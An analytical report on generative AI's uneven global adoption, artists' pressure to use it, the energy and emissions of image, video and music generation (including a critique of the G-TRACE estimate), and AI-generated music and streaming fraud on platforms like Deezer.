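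Countries vary widely around these averages. The United Arab Emirates led the world in the first quarter of 2026 with 70.1%. The United States, home of the best-known AI companies, ranked only 21st in the second quarter with 33.0%. South Africa reached 23.1% in the first quarter, according to IT-Online, slightly ahead of Japan at 22.5%.

Free chatbots have not narrowed the gap considerably, which suggests that price is not the main obstacle. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, published in October 2026, argues that technology is no longer the biggest bottleneck, because cloud services have made powerful tools cheaper and easier to get. The larger problems are unreliable electricity, slow connections, and a lack of skills and capable institutions. About 900 million people in sub-Saharan Africa are offline. In India, 23% of formal firms report using AI, compared with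 43% in the United States. New America's *Closing the Adoption Gap* (2026) also examines factors other than the models' technical capability that help or hinder adoption in the Global South.

The World Bank is probably right about most people and firms. A cheaper subscription doesn't help someone without electricity. But the price and the payment method still matter to a freelance illustrator who already has a laptop and an internet connection.

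In Mozilla's survey of software developers, the most common complaint about open models was the cost of computing. In South Asia, 28% of developers mentioned it, only slightly more than the 25% in Western Europe and Israel. These similar figures don't show that cost is an equal burden everywhere, because the survey reached only people who already work as developers and its regional breakdown has no category for Africa.

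### Do open weights reduce dependence?

A company can't withdraw a copy of an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded. Users of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos had no such protection when a US order forced the company to switch both models off. Users can also modify a downloaded model. In 2025, for example, Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that Chinese censors don't allow.

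Open weights also limit what a developer can charge. On 16 August 2026, DeepSeek raised its list prices for output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level. Customers of a closed model would have to accept such a rise or switch to a different model. With open weights, another company can host the same model and charge less.

Users of open-weight models still depend on developers for future versions. When Alibaba launched its video generator Wan 2.5 in September 2025, it offered it only as an online service. People could keep using the older versions, but they had no right to download the new one. Because the best open models are only months behind the leading ones, an old copy loses much of its value within a year or two.

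South Korea is a good test because it is rich and has its own AI companies. A Korean think tank counted 1,845 models that developers there published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026), an article in Chinese state media, reports that 49.3% of these models build on Chinese ones, up from 1.2% in 2023. Over the same period, the share that build on American models fell from 79.5% to 35.9%. Korean developers have mostly replaced one foreign supplier with another, although they can keep the models they have already downloaded.

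According to UC Today's *Mozilla Report*, Mozilla describes open-weight releases as Chinese government industrial policy, intended to spread Chinese models abroad and reduce dependence on American ones. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, describes how the policy reinforces itself. Low prices and open weights attract users, their use helps developers improve the models, and better models attract more users. The commission's job is to look for threats from China, which may have influenced the paper, but the growth of Qwen fits its description.

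It is unclear how long companies will keep releasing the weights of their best models. Mozilla estimates that open models account for roughly a third of AI use but 4% of revenue. If Chinese investors or the Chinese government stopped covering the shortfall in revenue, more developers might withhold their weights, as Alibaba did with Wan 2.5.

I think open weights reduce dependence more than they shift it from one supplier to another. A film school in Lagos can keep teaching with Wan 2.1 whatever Alibaba decides, but it could lose access to a closed service overnight. A government planning for the next decade has more reason than the school to worry about who will publish the next model, though it may have more suppliers to choose from. In *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, Dhanani (2026) sees India and the Gulf states expanding their offers to the Global South alongside China.

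Open weights give people access to a model but much less information about how it was trained. Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data. An illustrator can download one of these models for free and still have no way to find out whether its developer trained it on her drawings.

### Artists who want to refuse

Many professional artists don't want access to generative AI, and some of them can no longer refuse it. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 professional visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026. They recruited 35 at a convention or through artists they trusted. They recruited the other 343 through online communities and required evidence of their work, such as a portfolio. About three quarters of the participants made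 their living mainly from art.

Almost all participants (99%) disliked generative AI, and 85% never used it in their work. Roughly a third said bosses or clients encouraged them to use it, a third said they were discouraged from using it, and a third reported neither. Those who felt encouraged tended to be formally employed. One animator said AI was encouraged "to the point that it feels mandatory". Another participant's former boss had told staff that anyone who wanted a future in the company needed to embrace AI, although every department using it had reported that it did some things much worse.

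Freelancers more often than employees had clients who discouraged AI because of copyright, quality or reputation, and some freelancers chose their clients on that basis. A freelancer with loyal customers can turn down a project that requires AI, while an employee who objects may lose their salary. But few freelancers can be so selective, and several participants had to work from AI-generated images that clients sent them.

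Pressure to use AI also comes through the tools. Some artists kept an old version of Photoshop or repeatedly turned off new AI features. One stopped using Adobe's software for fear that the company would train AI on clients' work.

Among the participants, 57% said their power to negotiate with clients and bosses had fallen, and 6% said it had risen. A worker's bargaining power depends partly on being able to say no, and an illustrator's refusal matters less to a manager who can replace her with software or with another illustrator who uses it. Control over creative workers can therefore mean forcing AI on them as well as keeping it from them. Usage statistics can't show this, since Microsoft would count a designer whose boss insists on AI the same way as one who chose to use it.

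The percentages probably overstate how strongly artists in general oppose AI. Jiang and colleagues recruited largely through their own social networks and told people that the survey was about effects on the workplace, which may have attracted artists with complaints. The finding that some employers apply pressure is more secure, because credible individual accounts are enough to support it.

The survey also has very little data on poorer countries. Of the 372 participants who gave their location, 218 lived in the United States, 80 in Europe and 38 in Canada. Only 19 lived in Latin America, seven in South-East Asia and one in South Africa. Animation studios in the Philippines have long done contract work for foreign companies, and a client on another continent might demand that an animator there use AI. A studio that depends on the client's next order would probably find it harder to refuse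 than an American illustrator with a loyal following, but this survey can't test that.

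## The energy behind Ghibli-style images and AI video

In late March 2025, OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, and huge numbers of people used it to make their photographs look like frames from the films of Hayao Miyazaki, co-founder of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. At the trend's peak, ChatGPT gained a million users in an hour, according to Fortune (2025). Miyazaki has publicly expressed disdain for AI-generated art.

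In *Quantifying the Climate Risk of Generative AI*, Kausar, Latif and colleagues (2025) used a method they call G-TRACE to estimate that generating Ghibli-style images took 4,309 MWh of electricity and emitted 2,068 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The world's data centres use that much electricity in about five minutes. The total is small, but the calculation behind it is unreliable.

### How G-TRACE reached its total

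The method has four steps:

1. Count the posts with Ghibli hashtags on social media between May 2024 and May 2025, and treat each post as one AI image.
2. Remove duplicates, since one post can carry several hashtags, and label a sample of posts to correct the count.
3. Estimate the energy needed to make one image, and multiply it by the number of images.
4. Multiply the energy by a grid emission factor for the regions where the computers run.

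The paper's count is 25.8 million images. At 0.167 kWh each, they come to 4,309 MWh. At 0.48 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh, the emissions come to 2,068 tonnes.

The count has several problems. Kausar and colleagues say it covers TikTok, Instagram, Pinterest and Facebook, but their own hashtag figures for those four platforms add up to only 23.1 million. The count is larger than this sum, although removing duplicates should have made it smaller. Most of the posts carry the plain hashtag #ghibli, which fans also use for film clips and their own drawings. ChatGPT's new image generator existed for only about the last two months of the period.

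The energy per image is a bigger problem, because Kausar and colleagues ran a style-transfer method from 2016 on laptops and phones rather than measuring ChatGPT or any other current image generator. This method starts with a picture and repeatedly adjusts its pixels until a neural network detects the content of a photograph and the style of a painting in it, so every image needs a long calculation from scratch. A 1024 × 1024 pixel image took 48 minutes on a laptop with a graphics chip and more than three hours on a mid-range phone.

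Kausar and colleagues put the device's energy at 0.139 kWh per image. Over 48 minutes that averages 173 watts, about what a powerful laptop draws, so the figure probably comes from this test. They then multiplied it by a PUE of 1.2 to account for data-centre cooling, which laptops and phones don't use.

### Five values for the energy of one image

The same paper contains several other values. Its regional table gives 62.5 grams of carbon dioxide per image in the United States, which implies 165 Wh per image at 0.379 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh. Its table of energy use by platform works out at 62.5 Wh per post and adds up to only 1,519 MWh. The authors may have confused the units, since 62.5 is in grams in one table and watt-hours in the other. A third table lists 15 Wh for Stable Diffusion, an open image model, and 10 Wh for OpenAI's older DALL·E 2.

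A direct measurement is far lower than any of these. Futurism's *High Voltage*, which summarises an MIT Technology Review investigation, gives 1,141 joules of GPU energy for an image from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. That is 0.32 Wh, or 0.63 Wh when doubled to cover cooling and the rest of the server.

People made more than 700 million images in the first week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025), but OpenAI has not published how much energy they used. The table shows how many images 4,309 MWh would cover at each value of energy per image, and how much energy the 700 million images would have needed.

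| Energy per image | Where the value comes from | Images covered by 4,309 MWh | Energy for 700 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 Wh | Used for the G-TRACE total | 25.8 million | 117,000 MWh |
| 165 Wh | G-TRACE's regional table | 26 million | 116,000 MWh |
| 62.5 Wh | G-TRACE's platform table | 69 million | 44,000 MWh |
| 10–15 Wh | G-TRACE's table of models | 287–431 million | 7,000–10,500 MWh |
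| 0.63 Wh | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, with overheads | 6.8 billion | 440 MWh |
| 0.32 Wh | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, GPU only | 13.6 billion | 220 MWh |

If each ChatGPT image had taken 167 Wh, OpenAI would have needed almost 700 MW around the clock that week just to make images. That is more than the 495 MW capacity of the 27 turbines in the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI, and it is very hard to believe that a feature OpenAI had only just launched used so much.

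OpenAI's prices give a looser upper limit on the energy used per image. A month after the launch, it charged other companies about 2 cents for a low-quality image and 19 cents for a high-quality one. In Epoch AI's model, electricity was about 7% of the cost of a data centre. At that share, even if OpenAI made no profit, 2 cents would pay for about 17 Wh and 19 cents for about 160 Wh. The prices therefore rule out G-TRACE's value for low-quality images but hardly rule it out for high-quality ones.

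The true figure is probably above 0.63 Wh, because Stable Diffusion 3 Medium is a fairly small model. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a twentyfold difference in energy per image across the models it measured. Kausar and colleagues tested the sensitivity of their total only between 120 and 250 Wh per image, a range that excludes both values in their own table of models.

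### Counting phones and networks as well

G-TRACE counts only the electricity used to make the image. In *Understanding the Environmental Impact of Generative AI Services*, Berthelot and colleagues (2025) did a life-cycle assessment, which also includes manufacturing the equipment and everything the user needs to reach the service. They studied the Stable Diffusion website from August 2022 to August 2023, when it had 75 million visits. They assumed that half the visits led to one request and that each request produced four images, for a total of 150 million images.

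Researchers estimated the energy used in training by repeating a small part of it on one machine connected to a power meter. Energy use rose linearly with the number of training steps, so they could extrapolate to the full run. The model versions they list took about 62 MWh to train altogether, or 0.4 Wh for each image made that year. Software readings from the chips were about 20% lower than the power meter's, so studies that rely on such readings probably underestimate energy use.

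The year's total was 463 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, or 3.1 grams per image. Users' devices and the networks caused 45% of these emissions and more than 85% of the metal depletion. Berthelot and colleagues left out water because they had no reliable data, and they say their values for the impact of making GPUs are too low.

As with the minerals in phones, the share attributed to networks depends heavily on how researchers allocate it, because a fixed network uses nearly the same electricity whether or not it carries one more picture. Arcep (2026), the French communications regulator, treats data centres as the main part of generative AI's footprint and considers the effects of networks and devices uncertain.

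G-TRACE's total equals 80 grams per image, 26 times the life-cycle figure of 3.1 grams, even though G-TRACE includes much less. But at 3.1 grams each, OpenAI's 700 million images would have caused about 2,170 tonnes, almost the same as G-TRACE's total of 2,068 tonnes. The totals are close because Kausar and colleagues counted far too few images and gave each far too much energy, and these errors happen to cancel out. The G-TRACE total may therefore be about right for one week of ChatGPT images, but the paper is not a reliable basis for working out the footprint of a single image.

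### What companies disclose

Researchers have to use such indirect methods because the companies publish so little. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (Kim, Yoo and Chung, 2025) explains that the energy per request depends on how many requests a server handles at once, how busy it is and which components the researcher counts. Outsiders can measure all this for an open model on their own machine, but they don't know how OpenAI runs its servers. Axios' *AI's climate impact is still a black box* (April 2025) attributed the uncertainty to both this secrecy and the difficulty of measuring accurately at scale.

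Google has disclosed more than most companies. In August 2025 it put the median text prompt to its Gemini apps at 0.24 Wh. But Joshi points out in *Big tech's selective disclosure masks AI's real climate impact* that Google left out images and video, which take much more energy. Google evidently knows how to make these measurements, so technical difficulty is a poor excuse for the omission. In June 2026, Arcep (2026) recommended that public authorities collect and publish environmental data on AI, which would stop companies from choosing what to reveal.

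### Why video takes so much more energy

Most open image and video models use diffusion. The model starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each "denoising step" until a picture appears. Every step runs the whole network again, so 50 steps take about twice as much energy as 25.

A video model also has to keep the frames consistent with one another. Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025), in *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, worked out what this costs for Alibaba's Wan 2.1. The model divides a clip into small blocks, or tokens:

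tokens = (1 + frames ÷ 4) × (height ÷ 16) × (width ÷ 16)

The model then compares every token with every other one. A clip of 81 frames at 720 × 1280 pixels has about 76,500 tokens, which makes almost 6 billion pairs. Doubling the number of frames nearly doubles the tokens and so nearly quadruples the pairs. Doubling both the height and the width quadruples the tokens and multiplies the pairs by 16. Some of the model's other computation grows only in proportion to the number of tokens, so total energy use rises a little more slowly than the number of pairs.

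Delavande and colleagues tested this on an H100, and the measurements followed the prediction closely. They also ran seven models at their default settings. These are five of them:

| Model | Steps | Frames | Resolution | Energy per clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | 4 | 16 | 512 × 512 | 0.14 Wh |
| LTX-Video | 40 | 121 | 512 × 704 | 3.7 Wh |
| CogVideoX-5B | 50 | 49 | 480 × 720 | 25 Wh |
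| Wan 2.1, small version | 50 | 81 | 720 × 1280 | 90 Wh |
| Wan 2.1, large version | 50 | 81 | 720 × 1280 | 415 Wh |

The large version of Wan needed 31 minutes to make a clip of about five seconds. The GPU ran at close to its maximum of 700 watts throughout, using about 365 Wh. The processor and memory used most of the remaining energy. LTX-Video made a clip of about the same length with less than a hundredth of the energy. It's a smaller model that works at a lower resolution and compresses the clip much more before denoising. Delavande and colleagues did not compare the quality of the videos, so the table doesn't show whether a filmmaker could use LTX-Video instead.

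In January 2026, Chung and colleagues measured GPU energy use of 7 to 322 Wh per video (26 kJ to 1.16 MJ). The clip that used the most energy came from Tencent's HunyuanVideo. It took about four times as much as one from the large Wan model, so Wan used roughly 80 Wh. Delavande and colleagues reported 360 Wh of GPU energy for the same Wan model. Most of the difference is probably due to resolution, because Chung and colleagues ran Wan at 480 × 832, while Delavande and colleagues used a format with 2.3 times as many pixels. If energy use rises with the square of the pixel count, the larger format would need 5.3 times as much energy, which is not far from the measured ratio of 4.5.

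An energy figure for "an AI video" means little without the settings used to generate it. Willison, a software developer who summarised the MIT Technology Review investigation, reports that a five-second clip from a CogVideoX model took 700 times as much energy as a high-quality image. If that image is the 4,402-joule one Futurism describes, the clip took about 860 Wh, more than 30 times Delavande and colleagues' result for CogVideoX-5B. MIT Technology Review's reporters may well have used a newer version at a higher resolution, and their figure includes cooling.

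For AI video, changing the settings saves much more energy than switching to a newer chip. Chung and colleagues found that Nvidia's B200 typically used only 4% less energy than the older H100 under the same speed requirement. Users can often choose the settings, but many will accept the company's defaults.

### Who chooses where a request runs

Generating an image takes about the same energy wherever the server is, but the emissions depend on the local grid. Kausar and colleagues list grid emissions from 0.023 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh in Norway to 0.819 kg in India, a 36-fold difference. An image that takes 0.63 Wh to generate therefore causes about 0.01 grams of carbon dioxide emissions in Norway and 0.5 grams in India.

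These are averages for the whole grid, and they exaggerate what a company achieves by moving its work. Norway exports hydropower. If a data centre there uses another megawatt-hour, Norway may export one less, and a gas plant in a neighbouring country may have to generate that megawatt-hour instead.

The person who types a prompt usually can't choose which data centre processes it. The company that runs the service chooses, and normally doesn't tell the user which one it used. Hajiesmaili, Ren and colleagues note in *Towards Environmentally Equitable AI* (2024) that even a small business can choose a region when it rents cloud computers. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home uses electricity from their local grid. Everyone else depends on the operator, whose choice is limited by capacity, data-protection law and, for a few services, delay.

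This can separate users from the environmental harm in unexpected directions. India was ChatGPT's fastest-growing market during the Ghibli trend, according to Business Standard's *'India is now our fastest-growing market', says OpenAI COO on ChatGPT boom*. If OpenAI generated an Indian user's picture in Texas, people near a Texas power station breathed the exhaust.

### Routing requests to protect the worst-affected region

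Operators already move requests around to save money or carbon. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Environmentally Equitable AI via Geographical Load Balancing*, propose adding fairness to the calculation. Their algorithm looks for the routing plan x that minimises:

(1/T) Σₜ gₜ(x) + μc × maxᵢ Hc,ᵢ[(1/T) Σₜ cᵢ,ₜ(x)] + μw × maxᵢ Hw,ᵢ[(1/T) Σₜ wᵢ,ₜ(x)]

- gₜ is the cost of energy at all the data centres in period t, and T is the number of periods.
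- cᵢ,ₜ and wᵢ,ₜ are the carbon and water footprints of data centre i in that period. The water includes what power stations consume.
- Hc,ᵢ and Hw,ᵢ turn those footprints into local harm. An operator could make a litre count for more in a desert.
- maxᵢ picks out the worst-affected data centre.
- μc and μw set how much the operator will pay to reduce the worst burden.

Suppose one plan costs $100 and causes 10 tonnes of emissions in Texas and 2 in Denmark. Another costs $110 and causes 7 tonnes in Texas and 6 in Denmark. If μc is $5 per tonne and water is ignored, the plans score 100 + 5 × 10 = 150 and 110 + 5 × 7 = 145. The algorithm chooses the second plan because the lower emissions in Texas outweigh the extra $10, although total emissions rise from 12 to 13 tonnes.

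Li and colleagues simulated ten data centres in the United States, Europe, Singapore and Japan, using 18 days of activity from the language model BLOOM. The energy costs in the table are averages per site.

| Routing rule | Energy cost | Carbon at the worst site | Water at the worst site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest energy | $29,170 | 205 tonnes | 2,608 m³ |
| Lowest total carbon | $47,708 | 167 tonnes | 2,672 m³ |
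| Nearest data centre | $47,038 | 143 tonnes | 2,091 m³ |
| Li and colleagues' algorithm | $37,643 | 139 tonnes | 1,928 m³ |

Compared with sending requests wherever energy is cheapest, the algorithm cuts the worst site's carbon by 32% and its water by 26%, but raises energy costs by 29%. Compared with sending each request to the nearest data centre, which Li and colleagues describe as a common default, it cuts them by only 3% and 8%. The operator gains most in that case, saving 20% on energy. So the proposal would help residents considerably only where the operator has been concentrating work in places with cheap power.

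Minimising total carbon led to higher water use at the worst site than any other rule in the table. This is good evidence for Li and colleagues' main point that a company can improve its overall footprint while making things worse for one community.

Sharing out carbon emissions fairly is a strange goal, though, because a tonne warms the planet equally wherever it is emitted. The algorithm led to 17% more total emissions than the lowest-carbon rule. Li and colleagues reply that carbon is also a good indicator of local air pollution. That is true when comparing coal with wind, but not when comparing two gas plants if only one has catalysts, as at Southaven. Water makes more sense to share out fairly, but the simulation counted a litre the same in Nevada as in Denmark.

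The operator also sets μc and μw, so people living near the worst-affected data centre still depend on the operator's goodwill. A regulator could instead cap each site's water use in dry months and let the operator route its work freely within those caps. The caps would be simpler to check than a formula inside the operator's software.

### Effortless images and the "imperial mode of living"

The political scientists Ulrich Brand and Markus Wissen use the term "imperial mode of living" for everyday comforts, such as driving large cars, that rely on cheap labour and resources from elsewhere and leave much of the damage there. People can take part without intending harm, because prices and infrastructure make these comforts normal and distance hides the damage.

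Companies promise that anyone can use image generators to make pictures instantly and without limit. *Generative AI, Everyday Aesthetic Production and the Imperial Mode of Living* (2025), an essay in the journal *Critical AI*, argues that this promise makes the environmental costs look smaller than they are while also increasing them. It also draws on the philosopher Bernard Stiegler to argue that people come to depend on the companies' infrastructure while their pictures grow more alike, which makes the arrangement harder to challenge.

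The energy used to make still images gives little support to this argument. Someone who made ten images a day for a year would use about 2.3 kWh, at 0.63 Wh each. At the 0.43 kg per kWh implied by the GPT-3 estimates, that causes about 1 kg of emissions, as much as driving a typical petrol car 5 km. Using the life-cycle figure of 3.1 grams an image, the equivalent distance is about 55 km. Either way, a year of driving to work causes far more emissions.

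Most Ghibli-style pictures added to electricity use, because the alternative was no picture. Hardly anyone would have hired an illustrator to redraw their holiday photographs. An illustrator who works for three hours at a 100-watt computer uses as much electricity as generating about 470 images, but this comparison is fair only if the generated image replaces a drawing. Where an image did replace a commission, the electricity saved was worth very little compared with the fee the artist lost.

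Willison reports that AI companies defend video in a similar way, saying it has a smaller footprint than a film shoot. The Sustainable Production Alliance, a group of American studios and streaming companies, found in 2021 that its members' largest films caused an average of 3,370 tonnes of emissions each, and small ones 391 tonnes. At its default settings, the large Wan model makes 5.4-second clips, so a two-hour film would need about 1,330 of them. If each clip took 100 attempts and cooling added 20% to the electricity used, that electricity would cause about 29 tonnes of emissions. This estimate leaves out training, hardware and the people making the film, but the companies' claim is probably true when a generated film replaces a shoot.

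Most clips on social media don't replace a film shoot. If one service made 10 million of these energy-intensive clips a day, it would use 1.8 TWh a year and cause about 780,000 tonnes of emissions, as much as making 230 of the largest films. The concern in the essay about unlimited production is therefore much more convincing for video than for images, although a service could greatly reduce the total by using a model like LTX-Video.

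Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI and its materials, makes a related argument about "metabolic images" in *Eating the Future*. She says that generative AI now competes directly with people for land, energy, minerals and fresh water. This is a fair description of some places, such as a dry valley with a water-cooled data centre, but it is misleading about the effect of generating one more image.

The word "imperial" also only partly fits the geography. Indians were among the keenest new users of ChatGPT, and some of the clearest measured burdens of American AI fall on Americans. Brand and Wissen could answer that the middle classes of poorer countries increasingly share this way of living, but that would explain only the Indian users, not the burdens on residents of Southaven. The essay's claim about hidden harms is stronger, because the companies have withheld the figures users would need to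 judge them.

Berthelot (2024) argued in a talk that the environmental problem lies less in the technology than in its rapid and uncontrolled deployment as a service. That puts the responsibility mainly on the companies that choose the default settings. A user who gives up Ghibli portraits saves less energy than a car uses on a trip to the shops, but a video service that halved its standard number of denoising steps would save nearly half the energy of every clip, with some loss of quality.

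## Machine-made music and the streaming platforms

A company that runs an image service decides how much energy each picture uses. A music streaming platform has wider power because it also influences which tracks people hear and divides their subscription money among musicians. In 2022, André Holzapfel, a music technology researcher in Stockholm, asked what would happen if such a platform also composed the music.

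### Holzapfel's thought experiment

Political ecologists had already studied recorded music. Kyle Devine's book *Decomposed* (2019) showed that the industry used far less plastic once people stopped buying discs and tapes, but that its greenhouse gas emissions rose. Masters of Media's *The Political Ecology of Spotify* (2020) drew on Devine's work to argue that digital music is still a physical product.

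*Introducing Political Ecology of Creative-Ai* (Holzapfel, 2022) extended the approach to AI in the arts, starting with particular cases. Holzapfel's research group was studying several artists. One of them, Refik Anadol, used 45 terabytes of data for a single work, including the equivalent of 40,000 hours of audio, according to *Environmental and Social Sustainability of Creative-Ai* (Holzapfel, Jääskeläinen and Kaila, 2022). The footprint of such works was hard to calculate. *Towards sustainability assessment of artificial intelligence in artistic practices* (Jääskeläinen, Pargman and Holzapfel, 2022) found that artists' portfolios didn't say which models they had used or how long training took. Artists also built prototypes and reused old code, so it was unclear where one work ended and the next began.

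The chapter then turns to Jacques Attali, a French economist who argued in *Noise* (1977) that changes in music anticipate changes in the wider economy. Attali described four ways of organising music:

- In **sacrifice**, music is part of ritual and helps to keep violence within a community under control.
- In **representation**, people pay to hear musicians perform, for example in a concert hall.
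- In **repetition**, companies sell recordings, and people collect more of them than they have time to play.
- In **composition**, which Attali hoped would come next, people make music for their own pleasure.

Attali's claim about prophecy is hard to test, since a historian can nearly always find earlier music that resembles a later economy. His categories are still useful for asking who controls music and who earns money from it.

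Holzapfel imagines an "automatic composition network" controlled by a large streaming platform. The phrase recalls Attali's last stage, but here a company makes the music instead of amateurs. The platform already records what each listener plays and skips, so it could use that data to train a model that makes new music for her. The company would no longer need to pay a songwriter or a band for each play, so it would keep more of her subscription. Generating each track would take more computation than sending a copy of an existing one. Because nobody else would hear the same songs, only the company would know what people were listening to.

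Holzapfel concludes that corporate interests in creative AI raise severe concerns, even if the technology is artistically promising. He thinks only a broad alliance of researchers and artists can address these concerns.

Platforms had a reason to want cheaper music before generative AI. The journalist Liz Pelly, quoted by The Irish Times (2025), argues that streaming services gain financially when listeners don't care who made a track, because the services can then slip in discounted stock music. Tencent Music, which runs some of China's largest streaming services, had already moved partway towards Holzapfel's scenario by the time he published it. In November 2022 it said it had released more than 1,000 songs with synthetic voices, and that one had passed 100 million plays.

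### Many uploads, few listeners

Deezer, a French streaming service, publishes unusually detailed figures on AI music. In early 2025, it began using software to detect fully AI-generated tracks. *Generating Music, AI and Energy* (Strzelecki, 2025) cites an early count, and *Dream machine* (2026), a survey of AI in the creative industries, cites the 44% share below. The last column is calculated from the other two.

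| | AI tracks a day | Share of all uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | about 91,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | about 97,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | about 95,000 |

By October 2026 Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). The number of other tracks hardly changed in the first year of these figures. So AI music has added to what people were already uploading, although the detector may miss some AI tracks and count them as human.

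Very few people listen to these tracks. They account for 1–3% of streams on Deezer, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. At 2% of streams and 85% fraud, genuine plays of AI music would make up 0.3% of all streams on the platform.

This share may be higher elsewhere, because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. Some 53,000 people joined Deezer from other platforms in October 2026, and nearly 57% of them already had at least one AI track in their playlists (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). This figure shows how widely AI music has spread but not how much people play it, since it includes anyone with even one AI track among a thousand.

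Deezer contrasts the 57% with a survey by the polling company Ipsos, in which 74% of streaming users thought they had no AI music in their playlists. The two figures come from different groups of people, but many listeners evidently don't know that their playlists include AI music. In an earlier Ipsos test with two AI songs and one real one, 97% of people couldn't tell them apart.

### How the fraud works, and what platforms do about it

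Most streaming services put a share of their revenue into a pool and divide it according to the number of plays. A fraudster can collect a share by uploading thousands of tracks and having software play each one a modest number of times, so that none attracts attention. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a North Carolina musician with doing this using AI-generated songs. By their account, the scheme once reached about 661,000 plays a day. At half a cent each, that comes to about $1.2 million a year.

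Platforms pay royalties from a shared pool, so the money paid for AI tracks comes from other musicians. If a platform had a monthly pool of €1 million and AI tracks got 2% of plays, they would earn €20,000. With 85% of those plays fraudulent, €17,000 would go to fraudsters unless the platform caught them.

Deezer withholds royalties from any plays it identifies as manipulated. It has labelled AI music since June 2025, and it promised that listeners would be able to remove AI tracks from their search results by the end of 2026. In July 2026 it also announced that it would delete tracks linked to fraud or unplayed for months (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*). But it had not stopped paying for AI tracks as such, so those with real listeners still earned royalties from the same pool as other music.

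Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, banned AI-generated music in January 2026. Spotify said in September 2025 that it had removed 75 million spam tracks in a year. It tightened its rules on imitating artists' voices but let musicians choose whether to disclose their use of AI.

In the Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 80% wanted labels on AI music, including music made partly with AI. Outsiders can't easily supply this information. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that measuring how much synthetic music a service carries requires the platform's cooperation, which may not suit its interests. Cooperating does suit Deezer, which licenses its detection software to other companies, so its figures call for some caution. But Deezer would look no worse if it reported more listening to AI music, so the low share it gives is fairly credible.

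### Who owns the generators

People make the AI tracks on Deezer with outside services such as Suno and Udio. Investors valued Suno, an American start-up, at $2.45 billion in November 2025. They included Nvidia's investment arm, so the company that designs most AI chips also has a stake in AI music. Former Google DeepMind researchers founded Udio.

The three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued both services in 2024 for training on their recordings without permission. Two of them then started to make deals:

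- Universal settled with Udio in October 2025 and agreed to license its music for a new service. Udio stopped letting users download their songs.
- Warner settled with Udio and Suno the following month. Suno promised to replace its models with licensed ones and to limit downloads to paying users.

Universal and Sony were still suing Suno at the end of 2025. The record companies and developers that made deals kept the fees private, so songwriters could not tell from the announcements how much they would receive. The deals gave the record companies influence over how people may use the generators. Independent musicians have nothing comparable to offer a developer, even one that trained on their songs.

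Spotify said in October 2025 that it would develop AI products with the three record companies. This is far from Holzapfel's network, in which the platform would no longer need the record companies. Google is closer to it because it owns both YouTube and Lyria, a family of music models.

Holzapfel was right that machine-made music would become abundant, and that platforms would hold most of the information about it and set the terms on which people hear it. But the main producers have been outsiders, many of them trying to defraud the platforms. Deezer, at least, has used its power mainly to keep AI music away from listeners. Anyone can ask Suno for a song made just for them, but such songs have not replaced the shared catalogue.

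### The energy used to train music models

Researchers can estimate training energy by multiplying the number of processors by the hours they ran and by each processor's rated power. Strzelecki does this for Meta's MusicGen, which is well documented, and calculates that training the smallest version on 32 processors rated at 400 watts for 30 days used about 9 MWh. The two larger versions took two and three times as many processors, so training all three used about 55 MWh, or 4% of the estimate for GPT-3.

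Strzelecki raises the total for MusicGen and a related model to about 1 GWh by assuming that Meta trained them about twenty times. He bases this on the 16 versions available for download. But developers often make such versions by adapting an existing model, which takes much less energy, so the 55 MWh figure is more reliable.

Most academic models are far smaller. *Green MIR?*, by Holzapfel, Kaila and Jääskeläinen, examined 113 papers from a leading music technology conference, of which only 26 gave enough detail to estimate the energy used in training. The median model took 18 kWh to train, about three days' electricity for a one-person German household, but a few models used much more and raised the mean to 225 kWh. Papers with authors from companies accounted for 89% of the energy. None of the papers on generating music mentioned energy or the environment.

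Holzapfel and colleagues also estimate that all the model development behind one year's conference used 19 MWh and caused 7.6 tonnes of emissions. They multiply the median by the number of papers and then by 20 to allow for repeated runs. They call using the median conservative, but a total requires the mean, which would make both figures about 12 times higher. A single model accounts for most of the mean, so the true figure is very uncertain.

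### Generating a track or streaming one

In *Diffused Responsibility*, Passoni, Ronchini and colleagues (2025) ran seven models that turn text into sound. Like most open image and video models, they use diffusion. With 100 denoising steps, a ten-second clip took between 2.6 and 12.1 seconds to generate on a chip rated at 300 watts. At full power, the chip would use 0.2 to 1 Wh per clip, or 4 to 18 Wh for three minutes of sound.

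Energy use rose in proportion to the number of steps, but quality soon stopped improving. The best compromises between quality and energy mostly used 10 to 50 steps. At 25 steps, the model that used the least energy would need about 1 Wh for three minutes of music. These models make short clips, so a full song with vocals could take more. Strzelecki assumes 5 Wh per minute for commercial services, or 15 Wh for a three-minute song, which falls within the range. He had no measurements from Suno. Its users could check such guesses if Suno published the energy used per song, as *Towards Responsible AI Music* (2025) recommends.

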